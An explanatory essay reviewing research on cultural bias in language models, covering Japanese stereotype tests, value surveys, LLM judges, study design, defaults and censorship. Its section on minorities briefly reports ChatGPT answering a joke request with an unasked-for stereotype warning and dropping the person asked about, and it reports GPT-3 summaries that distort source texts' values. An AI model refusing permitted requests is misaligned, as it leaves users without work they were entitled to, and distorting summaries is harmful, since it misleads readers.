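### Tests translated from English

Surveys of values cover topics that matter in many countries. Tests of stereotypes are less useful outside the country they were written for, because stereotypes are local. Many tests in other languages are adapted from American ones, so a Japanese model could pass them without being tested for Japanese prejudices.

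In *JUBAKU*, Shiotani, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) had six native Japanese speakers write a test from scratch. Each item is a short conversation with two possible replies, one of which relies on a stereotype. In one conversation, someone wants help greeting a white exchange student. The unbiased reply is in Japanese, and the biased one is in English, which relies on the stereotype that white people speak English.

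Nine models chose the unbiased reply 23% of the time on average, with individual scores from 13% to 33%. Guessing would give 50%, and Japanese people who hadn't written the items chose the unbiased reply 91% of the time. The same nine models typically scored between 50% and just over 80% on three tests adapted from English.

The 23% doesn't show that models give biased replies three quarters of the time in ordinary use, because the writers kept an item only if GPT-4o chose the biased reply. They revised an item up to three times to get that result and discarded it if that failed, so GPT-4o was bound to fail the test. Nine other models also failed, which shows that they share its weaknesses but is little evidence of how common those weaknesses are. The comparison with people is also uneven, since the human judges had instructions to pick the unbiased reply, while the paper describes the models'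 task as choosing the more appropriate one.

Items about race and religion needed more editing before GPT-4o failed, while items about ethnicity and region needed little. An American company might well train its models harder against racial and religious prejudice than against, say, jokes about people from a particular Japanese prefecture. Also, some of the "Japanese" models began outside Japan. Three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and two are versions of Llama 3.1 that researchers trained further on Japanese.

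### Countries standing in for cultures

Nearly all these studies use a country as a stand-in for a culture. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling “Culture” in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues reviewed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture and all tested some substitute, such as nationality or food. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 tests and objected that many treat culture as a set of fixed facts or as values that everyone in a country shares.

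Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, can test this assumption by using patterns of agreement to infer whether a group has one shared set of answers or several. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied it to World Values Survey data from ten countries. Models sometimes produced no coherent consensus and sometimes produced far too much. Larger models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, showed stronger consensus than smaller ones in countries where people have several cultures, which national averages would hide.

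The most detailed evidence comes from Re³Culture, a dataset collected from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*). Participants filled in standard questionnaires about their values, then answered realistic questions about topics such as family and work and ranked the values behind each answer.

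Values differed almost as much between groups within a country, such as the young and the old, as between countries (average differences of 0.306 and 0.354). Models role-playing community members varied less than people did, and were generally closer to adults under 45 than to older adults. They were also closer to what people believed their community valued than to what those people valued themselves. A model that reproduces what people believe their society values would score well on a test that asks what "people here" think.

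Yao and colleagues also tested whether a questionnaire predicts which values people put first in a real situation. When two values mattered to a person's answer, their order in that person's questionnaire matched their order in the answer 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities changed with the subject. People ranked conformity above making their own choices in questions about law and rights, but below it in questions about the direction of their lives.

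If people's questionnaire answers barely predict what they themselves will put first in a particular situation, a model's answers are poor evidence about the advice it will give, for example, to a man whose brother wants money for a wedding. The prediction may be weak partly because a language model converted people's rankings into the questionnaire's categories, and any mistakes it made would lower the score. GPT-5.2 also screened the questions, and the researchers kept those on which models' answers differed between cultures, so the dataset might miss cultural differences that no model has learned.

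A person's advice doesn't fully reveal their values. One participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, the first for the sake of accuracy and the second for public order. When Yao and colleagues examined users' explanations in an earlier dataset for preferring one chatbot answer to another, only 11.4% mentioned values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Preference ratings are therefore a poor way to teach a model a community's values or to check that it has learned them.

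### Testing how cultures relate to one another

A model might know hundreds of facts about countries without grasping how the countries are related. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests for this. The researchers asked eight models the same question about 170 countries, for instance about the national dish, and recorded the probability of every possible answer. They then calculated how similar each pair of countries was. One number, the effective rank, estimates how many distinct patterns the resulting table contains. Another, the spectral gap ratio, measures how much the countries have in common. Together they give four types of subject:

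| | Countries have much in common | Countries have little in common |
|---|---|---|
| Few patterns | House numbers | Religion |
| Many patterns | Food | Currency |

Food belongs with the subjects that have many patterns and much in common across countries, because neighbouring countries share staples and ways of cooking. According to *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, all eight models treated food like currency, as if each country had its own with no overlap. But the 80 people in the human comparison group also rated national dishes as highly specific to a country, close to currency, so people may partly share the mistake.

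Model size made little difference, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama did better than the 70-billion-parameter one. All the models were open, and all the questions were in English.

The researchers also checked whether the score predicts anything useful. GPT-4o simulated users with the breakfast habits of ten real volunteers and asked six models for recipes, producing 1,200 conversations. A judge model rated the Llama models, which had scored well on structure, as asking better questions and suggesting more fitting recipes. Seven of the volunteers then rated some of the conversations. They ranked the models much as the judge model had, but they found the recipes repetitive, shallow or clichéd, and the judge model's ratings did not reflect this low overall quality.

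### When a model does the measuring

Using one model to judge another saves a great deal of money, and some evidence supports the practice. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which strong models agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. However, that work concerned the general quality of answers, and people from different cultures may agree more about quality than about manners or blasphemy.

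The evidence is worse on culturally sensitive questions. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied how people rate the safety of content in six datasets. Raters' cultural region helped explain their ratings even after accounting for age, gender and similar characteristics, and about 10% of the items were likely to pass as safe if the raters came from too few cultures. Models didn't reliably reproduce the human ratings, but they were somewhat useful for identifying the items that most needed raters from several cultures.

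Using a language model as a judge is riskiest when the measurement depends on what the model has learned about cultures. The *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) measures how specific a sentence is to a culture by asking a language model how common it is in that culture and in others. Its score averages three runs, which reduces random variation but not errors the model makes every time. A model that associates biryani only with India will rate a sentence about biryani as foreign to Pakistan in all three. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) used a judge to identify the cultural context of answers in different languages, and found that the context changed with the language of the question. The judge might miss a context it has learned little about, and the answers would then look culturally neutral.

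In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that a measuring instrument always helps to create what it measures, and that a language model contains no finished answer before it is prompted. In this view, a prompt is an intervention, and whoever writes it brings a worldview to it. In one example, LaMDA, an early Google model, gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used "important", "not important" or "unimportant".

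The experiments on tone, format and neutral options support a moderate version of this argument, in which a model's "values" depend at least partly on how the question is asked, as people's do to a lesser extent. The wording alone doesn't explain the answers, though, since ten models from several countries leaned the same way across changes of tone. Johnson doesn't conclude that there is nothing stable to measure either. He proposes a benchmark that uses sets of differently worded prompts and compares a model's full range of answers with the range in the World Values Survey, instead of reducing each to a single score.

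### What a sound study would look like

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot gives Indian users American advice about family obligations. They could begin with 20 versions of a request for advice, some written by people in India who mention local details but not the country. Khan and colleagues recommend publishing such plans before running the test, so that researchers can't pick the wordings that give the most dramatic result, and inviting others to try to overturn the findings.

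Next, the researchers should separate the effect of language from that of nationality. They could write each request in Hindi and in English, with and without naming India, which gives four conditions. Running each of the 20 versions ten times in each condition would give 800 answers per model. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* used a similar design, crossing Chinese and American models with prompts in Chinese and English and running each combination 100 times. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of who built a model from the effect of the language.

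Studies that use ratings also need to check whether the language of the question changes how a model uses the scale. A model may, for example, choose high ratings more often in Hindi. To control for this, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models, including Claude Opus 4.6, about all four societies in each language, as well as about each society in its own language. If a model rates two societies differently in the same language, that language's effect on the scale can't explain the difference.

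The results also need a sensible point of comparison. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for every country bunched near the middle of the scales. If India's real score on some scale is 50 out of 100, a model that answers 50 for every country matches India exactly without using any information about it. The paper therefore measures both accuracy and how far the answers differ from the global average. For advice in free text, the researchers could collect answers to the same requests from people in India and the United States, which would also show how much people within each country disagree.

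Indians of different ages, regions and religions should then rate the answers without knowing which condition produced them. A model could do some of the rating once its ratings of a sample had matched those of each group, not just the overall average. The researchers would report refusals separately and give the spread across wordings alongside each average.

This would show whether the advice differs and what triggers the difference, but not whether the training text causes it. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on official Chinese news, using Indian and American writing about families instead, and then give the 20 requests to each copy of the model.

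## When reproducing a meaning amounts to cultural bias

A measurement can show that a chatbot's advice about family obligations is closer to American views than to Indian ones. Whether that is a fault depends on what the chatbot ought to say, and many researchers never address this. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) reviewed 20 papers on cultural bias from that year. A quarter of them didn't define bias concretely, fewer than half explained clearly why the behaviour they measured was wrong, and only 35% gave specific examples of harm.

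### From reproduction to bias

The argument that reproducing a corpus can amount to cultural bias has five premises:

1. The corpus over-represents some communities' meanings.
2. Models reproduce those meanings.
3. When a prompt is underspecified, the answer usually follows the dominant meaning.
4. People from other communities get that answer too.
5. The answer misdescribes or disadvantages them.

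Saying that training text over-represents a language assumes a standard for how much of the text should be in that language. English has more speakers than any other language, and English speakers may be a larger share of chatbot users than of the world's population, so a developer could say that the mix suits its customers. But it is hard to think of a standard that would justify three times as many pages in Polish as in Arabic.

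Models also don't reproduce everything in their training text, because later training teaches them to reject many stereotypes. The argument requires only that they reproduce the meaning in question. A critic has to show that they do so in each case, since the evidence is much stronger for Chinese politics than for everyday values.

Some newer models seem to avoid the dominant answer. *AfriNORM* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B on the norms of the Yorùbá, a people of West Africa. The models chose a general answer over the Yorùbá one less than a tenth of the time. When the language changed to Yorùbá, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% to 89% and Llama's from 86% to 52%. These drops came mostly from confusion, not a pull towards general answers. This was a pilot test, and the percentages suggest it had only about 65 questions. The questions also seem to have had a Yorùbá setting,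 so they don't show what the models assume when a question has no setting.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Culture Within*. Their benchmark has 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, which the host should, according to the benchmark, put aside and open later. When the prompt named no country, the advice of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. However, models that had to pick a country themselves often picked Japan, so the default isn't always Anglophone.

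Naming the user's country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. But Indonesians then have to supply a detail that Americans can leave out, and they still get somewhat less suitable advice. The benchmark takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a reference site hosted by an Australian broadcaster, so some of the "correct" answers may be generalisations written for outsiders.

An unsuitable answer isn't always harmful either. A bride in Jaipur who reads about white dresses can ask again, but a job applicant assessed by a model usually can't. Bhandari describes a study by Rao and colleagues in which models scored interview transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. Changing the names didn't affect the scores, but the models favoured Western ways of speaking, such as more complex sentences, and gave the Indian candidates significantly lower scores.

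### Every answer takes a standpoint

Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, compare bias to the vantage point of a photograph, which anyone can identify but nobody can remove. If they are right, bias alone is not a fault, because every possible answer has some.

Even an answer that sounds neutral reflects a standpoint. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) points out that a model that constantly invokes rights, tolerance and inclusion may be expressing the professional norms of universities and technology companies. Those norms may be defensible, but calling them unbiased makes one morality the standard for judging all others.

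Giving every culture an equal share wouldn't solve this. *DiSCo* (2026) has models choose between everyday options from different cultures, and counts a model as unbiased if it picks each culture's option equally often. An equal split depends on how researchers divide up the cultures. For example, Scandinavia would get 75% of the answers if Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Italy were treated as four cultures, but 50% if Scandinavia were treated as one culture and Italy as the other.

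The objection succeeds against the claim that every tilt is bias, but not against the narrower claim that a tilt is biased when it misdescribes or disadvantages people. Similarly, a photograph of a house from the street is fine as a view of the front, but it is misleading if an estate agent uses it to show that there is no garden.

A critic can also ask for consistency instead of neutrality. *InsideOut* (2025) proposes that a model should take the same stance towards every culture, either as an insider or an outsider. A model that describes Thanksgiving as an insider and Diwali as an outsider fails this test, even if both descriptions are accurate.

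### When the default suits most people

A default can also be the most accurate answer available. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people who ask a chatbot for "the emergency number" are in the United States, where it is 911, and 20 are in Australia, where it is 000. The chatbot could follow several policies:

| Policy | Right for Americans (%) | Right for Australians (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
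| Always give 911 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Give each number in proportion to the askers | 80 | 20 | 68 |
| Give each number half the time | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Give both numbers and say which is which | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the chatbot can give only one emergency number, accuracy and fairness conflict. Always answering 911 is correct most often, but it gives every Australian the wrong number. Giving both 911 and the Australian number avoids this conflict and adds only a few words.

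Many questions have too many local answers to list, so chatbots can't avoid defaults. A majority default is easiest to defend if it fits the chatbot's users, who may differ from the people who wrote the corpus, and if those users can easily notice a wrong guess. They can easily notice that a chatbot has assumed a white dress, but not that it has made an assumption about whose budget counts. *DiSCo* reports that models are also harder to steer towards the cultures they rarely choose by default, so correcting the default may be hardest for the people it serves worst.

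Sometimes one culture's answer is better. Bhandari describes a benchmark by Nimo and colleagues on which medical models tended to recommend Western treatments and leave out traditional African ones. If a patient has malaria, recommending a drug that has passed clinical trials isn't biased merely because the patient lives in Ghana. But if a doctor there asks which remedies her patients have probably tried already, an answer that leaves out the local ones is wrong and could be dangerous.

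### Prejudice in a faithful picture

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that word embeddings contain bias only because they accurately reflect biased cultures, so someone studying a culture should rarely remove the bias. For example, a historian studying how Americans thought about women scientists in the 1950s would learn little from an embedding if the association between science and men had been removed.

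*Culture, Language, and Generative Language Models*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar case for language models. It compares them to dictionaries and grammars, which are less useful and less accurate if they can't describe rudeness or swearing. It recommends that developers of open models release versions with and without the later training that makes the models' behaviour acceptable.

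This is a good defence of a research tool if the picture is accurate, and the accuracy of the embeddings was much less certain for race than for gender. It doesn't justify using the same model to advise or sort people. A historian can use an association between men and science as evidence, but denying a woman a place on a physics course because of that association is discrimination.

An AI adviser doesn't necessarily have to match local opinion. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and treated any difference between their advice and the average local survey answer as misalignment. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and 1.85 points more individualist on whether a woman should continue her career after marriage.

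These figures are doubtful. For the question about careers, the audit cites item Q75 of the World Values Survey, but in the survey's published questionnaire Q75 is about confidence in universities. Even with the right item, matching the local average would be a questionable standard. A woman in Lagos may be asking because she disagrees with her neighbours, and a chatbot that matched the local average would give her their view. A good adviser would tell her how her relatives are likely to react and how that could affect her, then leave the decision to her. A model with information mostly about American families would do this badly, even if she liked its conclusion.

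### Summaries that changed a text's values

Summaries are a useful test because a summary that changes the values in the original text is wrong. Between July and October 2021, Johnson and colleagues had an early version of GPT-3 that had received very little later training summarise texts whose values differed from common American ones. They judged whether each summary kept the original values.

| Text | Value in the original | Summaries that kept it | Example of a change |
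|---|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law, 1996 | Gun ownership is a privilege, and public safety comes first | 4 of 6 | The law will lead to "the end of the right to self-defense" |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | Criticism of men's fantasy of conquering women | 3 of 9 | Women are attracted to dangerous men |
| Angela Merkel's speech on refugees, 2015 | The constitution and compassion require Germany to help | 6 of 20 | The speaker wants to limit immigration |
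| French government text on secularism | Secularism unites the country and protects liberty | 1 of 12 | Many people agree that Muslims threaten France |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | Men and women have equal rights to decide how many children to have | 7 of 8 | The UN's opinions about women "are all bad" |

The firearms summary also included a call for Australians to contact their representatives and demand a vote against the law. This is a clear misdescription, and nobody could defend it as what most readers wanted from a summary. It happened in one of six runs. The other failed summary blamed the Greens, a political party. Johnson and colleagues reply that rare errors matter when millions of people use a model.

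The evidence that the values became American is weaker. Many German politicians want to limit immigration, and French politicians have their own debates about Islam. GPT-3 may just have failed to detect de Beauvoir's irony. It also badly distorted an American text, a speech by Malcolm X.

The selection of cases may make the problem look more common than it was. Apart from the UN documents, the researchers reported only texts for which at least one summary had changed the values. They suggest that summaries kept the values of the UN texts because many countries had negotiated the wording, but their scoring was generous. One of the eight summaries of the convention stated that abortion is a human right, a claim that isn't in the extract, and the researchers seem to have counted that summary as faithful.

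Summaries can also change a text's framing when no cultures are in conflict. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that Llama and GPT-3.5 changed the framing in roughly 15% of their summaries of interviews and product reviews, and Phi-3 mini did so in 34.5%. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. To establish cultural bias, researchers would have to show that models change foreign texts more than comparable American ones, or that the changes tend towards American values.

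### A name as a sign of culture

Many chatbots know a user's name, and some of them remember it between conversations. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested what models infer from it. They took 900 popular first names from 30 countries and told models "My name is" followed by each one, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Another model judged whether each answer favoured a particular culture. The effect of a name was:

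effect = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share favouring it without any name

With Llama 3.1 8B, Korean and Russian names raised the share of answers that favoured those cultures by 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had no such effect. Even without names, the models favoured Japan and India.

A user called Ji-woo may be glad to get Korean breakfast ideas, or she may be a Californian whose grandparents came from Seoul and who wants to know how to cook some eggs. Her name is evidence about her, so this is another default that suits most people, and the same considerations apply.

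Models do worse with names that several countries share. Across four models, answers to people called James favoured the United States 12% of the time and Canada 0.6% of the time. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening. Most people called James probably do live in the United States, which has more than eight times Canada's population, but that difference can't explain a ratio of 20 to 1.

The guess is hard to notice, because a user who gave her name weeks ago has no reason to connect it with today's recipes. Pawar and colleagues therefore recommend that models state such assumptions so that users can correct them. Saying "I've suggested Korean dishes because of your name" would sound odd, but it would let Ji-woo correct the assumption and ask for pancakes instead.

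### Minorities within a country

A model that takes the perspective of the right country can still misrepresent people whose experience differs from the majority's. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026), open models summarised 154 interviews in which Americans told their life stories. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities and having few positive encounters with white people. A model's summary called this "hatred for white people". The interviewee and much of the training text were American, so telling the model to answer as an American would not have helped.

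Local text can contain the same prejudices. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 produced stereotypes in 63% to 79% of cases about caste in India and 69% to 72% of cases about religion. A model that reproduced Indian writing more faithfully could match the national average more closely but be even more biased against Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system.

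Developers often add safeguards against stereotypes, but these can lead a model to leave a group out. Jones (2024), in *Culture Machines*, asked ChatGPT to describe New York's birds in the voice of an African American birdwatcher. The reply was full of hip-hop slang and compared the peregrine falcon to Jay-Z. Minutes later, he asked for a joke featuring an African American birdwatcher. ChatGPT warned him about stereotypes and told a joke about a bird with a pencil instead.

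Jones objects that this implies nobody can mention a Black birdwatcher without causing offence. Race can matter a great deal to birdwatching, as Christian Cooper found when a white woman threatened to call the police on him while he was watching birds in Central Park. Two replies from an older chatbot don't show how often this happens. However, a test that only counts stereotypes would give the second reply full marks, even though it left out the person Jones had asked about.

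### When a closer match makes the answer worse

Bias is more than a gap between a model and a community's text, because training the model on more of that text can increase its bias if the text is censored. For example, a chatbot trained on the mainland Chinese web to serve Chinese users better may well give better advice about weddings and table manners. But its account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 will probably get worse, because censors have removed most of what people wrote about them. Official news has already made one model deny that China is an autocracy.

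The chatbot would then match its local corpus but misinform the people it was meant to serve, and the corpus would be a poor guide to what they think. Matching local text is valuable only to the extent that people could write freely. Some researchers already allow for this. Bhandari describes an Arabic safety test by Ashraf and colleagues that evaluates answers on controversial subjects from both the government's and the opposition's point of view.

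### What people ask for instead

The proposed remedies differ partly because their supporters disagree about who should decide what a model says.

People who want models made for particular places would let the community decide. An article in *Communications of the ACM* criticises most fine-tuning data for being a literal translation from North American English. It argues that communities should write their own, because people everywhere value politeness but disagree about what is polite. Someone still has to speak for the community, and that could be a government or a dominant caste. Local development also doesn't guarantee local values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that American values persist in Chinese models.

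More varied training data would address the imbalance in the corpus directly. Bhandari describes an experiment by Ananthram and colleagues in which models trained on more Chinese text showed less Western bias when interpreting images, even when the prompts were in English. Jones doubts that more varied data can eliminate stereotyping, because stereotypes dominate what people write and models return whatever is most predictable. Jones is too pessimistic, given the result with Chinese text, but more data helps only if the model lacks a meaning. It doesn't settle which meaning the model should give an underspecified prompt.

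Others want a chatbot to give several answers side by side. This suits pluralists, who hold that conflicting values can each be legitimate. Neuman warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people fall into camps with incompatible values. But a chatbot that lists every view may give a bad one the same standing as a good one.

*From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) suggests a way to choose which answers to include. Literary scholars can reject an interpretation and still recognise that the evidence supports it well. In a story by Karen Blixen, the narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader may connect this with her approaching death, and another may find it gently funny. Both readings fit the text, while a reading based on an invented quotation would not. Advice about families is harder to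 check this way because there is no text that everyone can consult.

A chatbot could also ask the user a question, which leaves the decision to the person affected. Arif and colleagues' results suggest that this would often work, since naming the country made the advice fit much better. But the models' advice also followed false statements about a country. When the prompt wrongly stated, for example, that Indonesians open presents immediately, the share of advice that fitted the real norm fell to 16–18% for Llama and Gemma and to 43% for Qwen. A user who repeats a stereotype about her Indonesian neighbours is therefore likely to get advice based on it.

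The chatbot also has to ask the right question. The man whose brother wants money could truthfully answer that he is Indian, but that would reveal very little about his family. Asking who usually decides such things at home would reveal more.
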